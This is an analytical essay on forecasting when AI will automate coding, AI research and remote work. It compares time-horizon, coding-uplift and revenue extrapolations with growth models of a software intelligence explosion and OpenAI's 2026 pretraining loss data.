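METR's time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra, but growth has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Using 4.5 months instead of 4 moves Kokotajlo's modelled date for AC from June to October 2028, AI Futures Project told a reader.

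The simplest calculation starts from METR's spring 2026 measurement that AI could complete software tasks of about 3.1 hours with 80% success (its 80% horizon). Kokotajlo had just lowered the 80% horizon he thinks AC requires from three years of work to one. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow about 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, so AC would arrive in mid-2029. Kokotajlo's own model gave an earlier date, partly because it accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

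Nobody knows whether one year is the right requirement. For the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Lifland had used ten years and a fellow forecaster six weeks. One reason to require a long horizon is that METR's tasks are fairly clean and a computer can score them, whereas a programmer's job includes vague requests and old code that nobody fully understands. Greenblatt estimated for Redwood Research that AI's horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. With four-month doublings, that difference would delay the forecast date by only four to six months. But AI Futures Project thinks it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI could complete very long tasks of the kind METR sets and still lack some skill that a company's programmers have.

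The current time horizon is uncertain too. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has to guess how long a person would take. Cotra also notes that the best models can now do nearly all the tasks in the set, which makes it hard to compare their abilities. METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours for one model's 50% horizon covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Later, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

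### Do the doublings get shorter?

AI Futures Project argues that AI's horizon probably won't keep doubling at a steady rate. If AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point become infinite, which can't happen through steady doubling. So the doublings should get faster, even if AI doesn't help with the research. But they could slow down if companies run short of chips, electricity, money or new researchers.

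The table shows how much this matters. It gives the number of months until AI reaches each required horizon, starting from 3.1 hours and assuming that the next doubling takes four months.

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work (250 hours) | 19 | 25 | 33 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 25 | 37 | 57 |
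| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 29 | 51 | 94 |

If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, and the forecast date hardly depends on whether AC requires a horizon of one year or ten. If each doubling takes a tenth longer, that difference moves the date by about three years. Past data don't show which column is right, because curves of all three kinds can fit the few years METR has measured about equally well.

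In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa found that changing one number in the AI Futures Project's model could move the Automated Coder (AC) milestone from 2028 to 2049. That number sets how much harder or easier each doubling of time horizon is than the last. Kwa thinks researchers have defined time horizon too loosely to pin the number down.

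Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizon at all. It tracks the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do, *f*. If AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest, research labour becomes more productive by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The share then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 73% requires an efficiency gain of about 4 to 67 times, so this step is very uncertain. In the median simulation, AI becomes able to do 99% of AI R&D in 2032.

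That date comes from deliberately cautious assumptions. The model assumes that AI never quite reaches 100% automation and that people can't make up for a task AI does badly by doing more of something else. Kwa got a date after 2036 only by assuming both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. So a forecaster can reject ever-shorter doublings and still expect nearly complete automation of AI research within about a decade, provided that computing power keeps growing and algorithms keep improving. But Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, and can't test it on earlier years because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

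### Coding uplift

Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. AI Futures Project has given this measure the most weight since August 2026, because it is less uncertain about which uplift corresponds to AC than about which time horizon does. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates (uplift − 1), which it assumes doubles at a steady rate.

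Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20x at AC. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026 puts AC in May 2028. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates of present uplift that Lifland and colleagues discuss, with the same doubling time and requirement.

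| Present uplift | Where it comes from | Months to 20x | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | High end of METR's study | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt's estimate for all AI R&D labour | 24 | August 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its study's result is too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. The study, published in February 2026, is also older than the other evidence. If uplift was 1.2x in February and then grew at Kokotajlo's rate, it would have been nearly 1.5x by August, and AC would arrive in late 2028 instead of May 2029.

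The 4x figure is the geometric mean of what Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026, and they probably overestimate how much AI helps them. People find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. Greenblatt's 1.7x was a private estimate that covers all the labour in AI R&D, so his figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Despite this disagreement, the dates in the table differ by less than three years.

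The growth rate is at least as uncertain. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this doubling time to 3.5 months because the model behind the later figure was further ahead than Anthropic's usual trend would predict for its date. They point out that a constant bias in the surveys wouldn't explain the growth. But the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 1.25x was a median among people chosen as some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a different kind of average.

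Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression was that growth is slower. Choosing 3.5 months would put AC in November 2027, and choosing 7 months would put it in early 2029. The required uplift matters less, since using the 32x from the median case of the group's full model would delay AC by only three and a half months.

A reader of AI Futures Project raised the more basic problem that AI might make each programmer much faster and yet produce nothing without one. In that case, no company would fire its programmers, however large the uplift became. Suppose programmers produce 100 units of work with AI and, because uplift is 20x, would produce 5 without it. The company would keep the AI over the programmers only if AI alone could produce more than 5 units, and an uplift figure doesn't show whether it could.

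The group replied that AI is taking over more and more of the coding and will continue until it can do all of it, so uplift is a fair guide to how close that point is. This seems reasonable as long as the remaining human work keeps shrinking and none of it is both essential and unusually hard for AI. Brendan Halstead sees a possible obstacle in AI's poor judgement about what is true and its tendency to do something other than what people want, which already limit its usefulness. If these improve more slowly than AI's technical skill, growth in uplift could slow just before AC. Uplift could also understate how close AC is, since managers might start giving work directly to AI well before programmers become 20 times faster.

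### Revenue

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doubts that anyone can say how well AI must score on tests before it can do all remote work. He prefers to extrapolate dollar amounts, so he estimates the wages paid for remote work. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of those wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because such jobs are less common in most other countries.

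He then asks when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion. In April 2025, when he wrote, extending its exponential growth gave seven or eight years. He thinks growth will slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's annualized revenue had also been growing linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter. Continuing that linear growth would take centuries to reach $20 trillion, which he considers far too pessimistic. He settled on a path in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. His median for full remote work automation was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

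Greenblatt replied with a much shorter extrapolation, based on AI companies' revenue instead of Nvidia's. He assumed that the companies would capture about 10% of the $20 trillion in value, so they would need only $2 trillion in revenue. They were earning about $20 billion a year, and that was tripling annually:

log₃($2 trillion ÷ $20 billion) = log₃(100) ≈ 4.2 years

That gave a date of late 2029. Much of the difference from Erdil's seven or eight years comes from the 10% assumption. If AI companies had to earn the full $20 trillion, they would take 6.3 years to get there at the same growth rate. Greenblatt didn't much trust the method either. He gave about a 30% chance that growth would stay exponential or better all the way to $2 trillion, and concluded only that remote work automation in under four years looked quite plausible.

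In December 2025, AI Futures Project used a far higher threshold, $100 trillion a year, and still projected that revenue would reach it by the end of 2031 because it assumed 4.1-fold annual growth. By August 2026 the group was modelling revenue as a function of AI's ability instead of time. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index, which was rising about 15 points a year. The group expected growth to slow, and its median estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year.

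Revenue has kept up with the exponential forecasts so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning $30.5 billion a year in December 2025, and Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion. If that forecast is right and revenue then triples each year, it will reach $2 trillion in the summer of 2029, slightly earlier than in Greenblatt's calculation. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about double that of a year earlier (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Over that year, its annualized revenue grew by nearly $60 billion a quarter, about three times as much as in the period of linear growth Erdil described.

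Nvidia now needs about 5.4 more doublings to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would get there in spring 2032, at the early end of Erdil's original extrapolation. If the next doubling takes a year and the growth rate then falls by 30% with each doubling, it would take about 14 years, until around 2040. Nvidia's fast growth in the year since Erdil wrote has shortened his slower path, but growth could still slow.

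It's also unclear how closely revenue follows ability. Readers of AI Futures Project pointed out that competition between similar models could hold prices down while ability rises. They also noted that revenue could rise while ability stays the same, if companies run trial projects or suppliers finance their own customers. Erdil found that revenue per AI chip had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, at about $10,000 a year for the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. Although models had improved a great deal, nearly all revenue growth had come from using more chips. If that continues, a revenue forecast will depend mostly on how many chips the industry can build and sell.

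Erdil also argues from computing power. He expects AI to need at least as much of it as the brains of the people it replaces, because AI's advantage shrinks as tasks become more like those that human brains evolved to do. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that AI agents do. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would make all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 equivalent to about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

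This argument depends heavily on the estimate for the brain and on how efficiently future AI uses its chips. It is also about AI doing all the work, and AI might be able to do any remote job several years before there are enough chips for it to do every remote job at once.

### The dates that AI Futures Project now gives

In August 2026 Kokotajlo found that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates for AC, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the parameters without working out the results first. The group admits that its members may still have leaned unconsciously towards values that confirmed what they already believed. The three forecasters' medians were more than two years apart:

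| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's dates are later than his model's, mainly because he expects the model to contain unnoticed mistakes and because companies may run short of good training data.

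By November these forecasts were outdated. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. It would also have to do all the coding, so AC should arrive no later than it does. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was November 2028.

They reached the new dates by extending several trends to the Superhuman AI Researcher:

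| Trend or model | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate of present acceleration | February 2027 |

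Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from AI doing more of the research, so their dates could be too late. The full model includes this acceleration and gives the earliest date. When the group also required the simulated futures to show only a small acceleration in May 2026, the model's date moved later.

Most of these methods depend on what has happened inside Anthropic, so they don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration in AI R&D there was the biggest single influence on the forecasters. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't easily check which figure is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration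 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

### From an automated coder to an automated office

AC concerns one occupation at one company, so a date for AC isn't a date for remote work automation. Accountants, customer service agents and architects could all still have jobs that AI can't do when AC is reached.

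Coding is also unusually easy to automate, because AI companies understand the work and can check programs automatically. To train AI for most other office jobs, they need examples and feedback from workplaces they don't run. AI Futures Project's later date, for TED-AI, corresponds to remote work automation.

The time between automated AI research and automated remote work depends on whether AI that can do AI research could quickly learn everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings have no bearing on this. The findings are evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but people who expect slow progress mostly doubt the step from there to other work, because they think AI will need data from other fields that automated researchers can't produce on their own. Someone with this view could accept every extrapolation to an automated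 researcher in 2027 and still expect remote work to be automated much later. Tadepalli also thinks part of Anthropic's acceleration probably came from having more computing power for experiments, which would make even the date for automated research less certain.

Erdil questions whether AI R&D will be automated before remote work in general. He thinks that a researcher's job is messier than people assume and that automating it won't be much easier than automating other remote work. If he's right, the gap between the two would be short, but only because automated research would arrive late. AI Futures Project also expects a short gap, because it thinks automated research will arrive soon and quickly lead to the automation of the remaining remote work.

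## Growth models of the time from automated research to superintelligence

Erdil and AI Futures Project disagree much more sharply about how fast AI would improve once it did the research itself. Extrapolating trends can't resolve this disagreement, because people did most of the research behind every past trend. Forecasters therefore use growth models, which are equations that relate a company's research to its progress. Most of these models estimate the time until superintelligence. If AI could take over before becoming superintelligent, the wait for takeover capability would be shorter than those estimates.

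### How AI research could feed on itself

Suppose AI does part of an AI company's research. The research produces better methods, so the same chips can train a more capable AI or run more copies of it. The improved AI then does more of the research, or does it better, and reaches the next improvement sooner than people would have.

Two things weaken this loop. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of software efficiency takes more work than the last. They also have to test most ideas by training models, and better software doesn't supply more chips for the tests. If the loop overcomes both, AI software improves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If it doesn't, progress could still be much faster than today's but would slow down unless the company kept adding chips.

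Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, explains the usual measure of the loop's strength in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026):

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is 2, doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency twice. Once AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research, but twice as many researchers are working on it. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores the chips needed for experiments, this gives:

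time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before if *r* is 2, equally long if *r* is 1, and about 1.19 times as long if *r* is 0.8. An explosion therefore requires *r* above 1, and a fairly small error in *r* can make a forecast wrongly predict an explosion or wrongly rule one out.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's earlier model starts well before AI has replaced human researchers. He split the research behind AI software and chips into many tasks, then estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, so it can grow through more chips or better algorithms.

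Suppose AI that can do 100% of the tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20%. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the transition would take four years. But AI that can do 20% of the tasks already helps with research, and it helps more as its share rises. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, the remaining factor of 100 would take one year instead of two, and the whole transition would take three years.

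The model calculates AI progress continuously, as a feedback loop. The amount of research done depends on the share of tasks AI can do and on the chips available for experiments and for running AI. This research raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns. Software efficiency multiplied by the computation used in training gives effective compute, which determines the share of tasks AI can do next.

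With Davidson's original settings, the model put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project reports that newer data move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The factor that separates 20% from 100% is harder to correct, because nobody has seen AI go all the way from one to the other. In the example, a factor of 100 would have halved the time at a constant growth rate. The model can also continue beyond AI that does every cognitive task, but Davidson doesn't claim it is meant to do this well, so it is a better guide to the years before full automation than to the time from then until superintelligence.

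### Human working time divided by a speed-up

*AI 2027* directly estimates the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, which it divides into steps between research milestones. For each step, it estimates how long the existing human researchers would take without AI, then how many times faster research would go with the AI available at the start and at the end of the step.

For example, suppose people alone would need ten years, and AI makes research 5 times faster at the start and 20 times faster at the end. The research would take two years at the first speed and six months at the last. The actual time is between these because the speed-up rises along the way. If it rises smoothly and reaches 10 when half the work is done, the research takes about 13 months. The forecasters ran this calculation as a simulation, with uncertain values for every quantity.

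The method is easy to argue with because a critic can accept the speed-ups and reject the human working times, or the reverse. But it is very hard to estimate how long people would take to build a superintelligence unaided. The forecasters inferred a figure for diminishing returns from the first gap and used it to estimate some of the later human working times. If they misjudged the first gap, they probably misjudged the later ones in the same direction. They also assumed that the company got no more chips during the takeoff, which by itself would make the forecast takeoff too slow.

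AI Futures Project later found a different mistake in the companion model, which forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. That model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. It left out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Correcting this and lowering the estimate of how much early AI systems speed up research moved the forecast about two years later.

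### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The group's next model, from December 2025, covers the whole sequence in three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, and the model estimates when by extrapolating trends. In the second, AI goes from automating coding to matching the best human researchers at choosing experiments. In the third, AI does all the research, and the model tracks progress until it reaches superintelligence or slows down.

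The second stage goes quickly if automated coding greatly speeds up research, if AI already has good research taste when it masters coding, and if that taste improves fast. Coding matters less as the process continues, because a company with unlimited programmers can write the code for any experiment almost at once but must then wait for chips to run it. Better taste still helps, because well-chosen experiments produce more progress from the same chips.

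Whether the third stage speeds up by itself depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The group judges this from three estimates: how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much research each gain in efficiency takes. For the second estimate, the group looked at how fast AI has passed through the range of human ability on other measures.

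The result is a ratio between the lengths of successive doublings of research speed. The table shows how long five and ten doublings would take if the first took four months. Ten doublings make research about a thousand times faster.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long | 11 months | 13 months |
| Equally long | 20 months | 3 years 4 months |
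| 1.2 times as long | 2 years 6 months | 8 years 8 months |

If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 3.2 times as long as the first one, compared with about 26 times as long if the ratio is 1.2. *AI 2027* had a ratio of about 0.7. The newer model's median ratio was about 1.2, so improvements in taste alone would not typically cause an explosion. The uncertainty was large, though, and the doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations.

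A ratio of 1.2 leaves out the company's new chips and any further help from automated coding, so it doesn't mean that takeoff lasts eight years. With Eli Lifland's settings, the complete model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These take longer to speed up than software, so he raised the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move into kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

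Lifland's probabilities imply a 40% chance that the process takes more than three years. If the cumulative probability rises evenly between one and three years, his median is about two years and four months. That median covers both the second and third stages, so the median time from fully automated research to superintelligence would be shorter.

Daniel Kokotajlo also leaned towards faster takeoffs, but he trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when AI will automate coding. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than new evidence about which numbers to put in the model. The shift from 0.7 to 1.2 supports his view. It came mostly from a new way of estimating how quickly AI's taste improves, and the group made it without having seen any takeoff.

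### Retraining, and better estimates of taste

In the August 2026 version of the model, Lifland and colleagues began to simulate the leading company's training runs, a step they had overlooked. A company that discovers a better algorithm can't benefit fully until it has trained a new AI with it. Including this step made takeoff somewhat slower in the model's forecasts, and very fast takeoffs less likely. Automated researchers might still make discoveries very quickly, as Kokotajlo argued, but their successors would arrive only as fast as the company could train them.

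They also factored in early results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste on problems with checkable answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well as expert humans on those problems. Lifland raised his estimate of AI's rate of improvement in taste from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, still below Brendan Halstead's 2.69 and Kokotajlo's 3. He also raised his estimate of how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median researcher does, from 3.7 times to 4 times.

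The group defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. If each equal step up in ability keeps multiplying the value of an experiment by the same factor, Lifland's change raises the value of that AI's experiments from about 14 to 16 times that of the best human's. But AI does best where it can check its answers, so it may have worse taste in the research that matters most.

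Halstead accounted separately for AI speeding up chip production by limiting the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI. Each simulation randomly used a limit of ten years, five years or two years, or no limit. The limits rule out gaps of more than five years in half of his simulations. Together with his six-month minimum in a quarter of them, they narrow his forecast at both ends.

By November, the model had greatly underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic implied a speedup of about 1.7 times. According to Lifland and colleagues, even the fastest of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that large a speedup so soon. In the simulations that matched it, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The second stage would then be well under way before the first ended,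 so less of it would remain once AI could do all the coding.

The forecasters hadn't settled why the model was wrong. A model that underestimates AI's effect on research before full automation may underestimate it afterwards too. But AI may instead have automated the easy parts of research unusually quickly, with the hard parts still to come. Lifland and colleagues also used a simple model of Davidson's that gives superintelligence in about a year if a software intelligence explosion happens. This estimate is useful for judging how fast an explosion would be, but not how likely one is.

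### A simpler model without an explosion

Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR gives much the same dates for automated research as some more complicated models, but treats what follows very differently. Its central equation is:

growth in *S* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human research labour and *C* is computing power. AI does a share *f* of the research tasks, and dividing *L* by 1 − *f* accounts for the resulting speed-up. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power help, respectively, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

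Kwa's assumptions rule out a software intelligence explosion. With a fixed number of people and chips, an explosion requires better software to increase the labour term faster than β slows research down. As AI comes close to doing everything, this means α times *v* must exceed β, where *v* is the speed at which efficiency gains turn into automation. Kwa's highest values for α and *v* are about 0.35 and 0.67, so their product is at most about 0.23, which is below the lowest value for β, 0.3. Even in this favourable case, each doubling of efficiency takes about 5% longer than the last. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, it takes about 50% longer.

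Yet most simulations show AI becoming between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, with research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. This is possible because Kwa assumes that human research labour doubles every year until 2029 and computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, with both growing more slowly afterwards. So AI could make very large progress within a decade without an explosion, but the progress would be spread over years, and a shortage of chips would slow it down.

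Kwa doesn't offer the model as a forecast of takeoff, because the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate factor. If AI with superhuman taste could make research many times more efficient, progress after full automation could be faster than the model allows. To choose between the two models, a forecaster therefore has to decide whether selecting experiments is a skill that AI can improve far beyond the human level or mostly part of ordinary research planning.

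### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

Erdil doubts that a software intelligence explosion will happen, largely because research needs computing power as well as thought. Millions of automated researchers would soon have more ideas than their company had the chips to test. If thought can't easily replace computing power, extra researchers add less and less, and progress slows to the pace at which the industry can build chips and power stations.

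How serious this is depends on how well labour can make up for missing chips. Economists often describe this with the formula:

research speed = [*a* × labour^ρ + (1 − *a*) × chips^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *a* is labour's share in producing research, and a lower ρ means that the two inputs are harder to substitute for each other. The table holds chips at their present level and sets *a* to a quarter, which is within the range Kwa uses. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the one in Kwa's model. AI Futures Project's median estimate of ρ is −0.15, and the last column shows a much more severe shortage.

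| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 100 times | 3.2x | 2.4x | 1.3x |
| 1,000 times | 5.6x | 3.2x | 1.3x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.8x | 1.3x |

If the last column is right, Erdil's objection is strong, because no number of automated researchers could speed up research by more than a third without new chips. The first two columns differ little in the first two rows but greatly in the last row. Kwa similarly notes that the ratio of labour to computing power changes by only 10 to 100 times in the period that matters for dating automated research. The choice of column matters more after that, when AI labour could grow far more.

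The table also helps interpret the recent evidence from Anthropic. Research labour would have to be about 8 times as productive in the first column, or 11 times in the second, to make progress 1.7 times faster with the same chips. Both figures are close to Cotra's rough estimate that AI makes researchers ten times faster. A 1.7-fold acceleration would be impossible in the last column, so if METR is right about how much of the acceleration AI caused, the most severe version of the chip shortage is already wrong.

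METR found that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't a big part of the explanation for Anthropic's speedup. But if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments, which Erdil expects to run short. The company's progress would then be weaker evidence of what AI could do with a fixed supply.

Those who expect an explosion also question whether labour and chips are so separate. A fixed stock of chips can support more research if AI chooses its experiments better, stops hopeless ones early or draws conclusions from small tests that hold at larger scale. This is the main role of research taste in the AI Futures Model, where better taste raises the value of every experiment and so isn't subject to the limits in the table. But if a method works only in very large models, even a perfect judge of experiments might have to train one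 to find that out.

Some algorithms become more useful as training runs get larger, which complicates estimates of *r*. Davidson gives an invented example of a method that saves roughly a tenth of the computation in a small training run but three quarters of it in one 100,000 times larger. Companies have been enlarging their training runs rapidly, so they may have credited better algorithms with gains that also depended on more chips. During a software intelligence explosion there would be few extra chips, so the same kind of discovery would help less.

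Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies seem to compare new algorithms with those from only a few months or a year earlier. In another invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computation it used in 2025. To match the new model with the old algorithms, it would have needed ten times the 2025 amount. The new algorithms therefore look about 3.3 times as efficient, but at the 2025 scale they would be only 2.5 times as efficient.

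Because *r* depends on growth rates, the correction in this example would lower it by about a quarter. An estimate of 2 would fall to about 1.5 and still imply an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and imply none. The correction may be small compared with the other uncertainties, but it could determine whether an explosion is expected if *r* is near 1. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, and he wants companies to publish the real ones.

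Better data may be as important as better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared small models trained with every combination of publicly known methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale tested, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer model designs. AI could do a lot of the work of improving data, such as filtering web pages and extracting cleaner text, but not all of it if the useful data had to come from laboratories, offices or other places outside the company. The largest models tested were tiny by the standards of AI companies, and the relative gains from data and model design may be different at the scale those companies use.

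The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the loop as a whole. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He cites diminishing returns, the difficulty of real research compared with tests, and the exponentially growing resources that companies have needed to keep up the pace. His estimate is much further from an explosion than AI Futures Project's median case, which falls only moderately short of one.

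Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic, a few weeks later, weakens that part of his case. It doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because even a weak loop can speed up progress for a while. A company gets a boost when its AI suddenly becomes useful for research, but that boost may or may not keep growing. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that better data might change his conclusions.

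### The faster fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data. If so, improvement in prediction should be a good measure of underlying progress.

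*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, which is called loss or log-perplexity. A model reads the start of a text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A lower loss means better prediction.

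OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own projects that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of training runs, would have suggested a slowdown.

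A feedback loop from AI research would produce a faster fall like this, and Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. The fall also has a more ordinary explanation. On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026. The company's president described the resulting model as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then have used its spare computing power to train several larger models in quick succession, with people doing most of the research.

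The size of the change fits this explanation fairly well. On the fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. Over all four years, the fall averages about 0.05 a year. If OpenAI was only catching up, that average is its underlying rate of progress, about twice the rate of the early line and a third of the rate of the recent one. The fall should then slow again once the company has used its backlog of ideas and chips, whereas it should continue or get faster if AI research was driving it.

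The measurements may also be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could distort the early part of the curve but wouldn't easily explain a break in 2026. The post also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The post describes this as unlikely, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

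Even an accurate loss figure misses much of what makes AI capable. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, although AI improved greatly in that time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own falling loss curve and noted that it also leaves out reinforcement learning.

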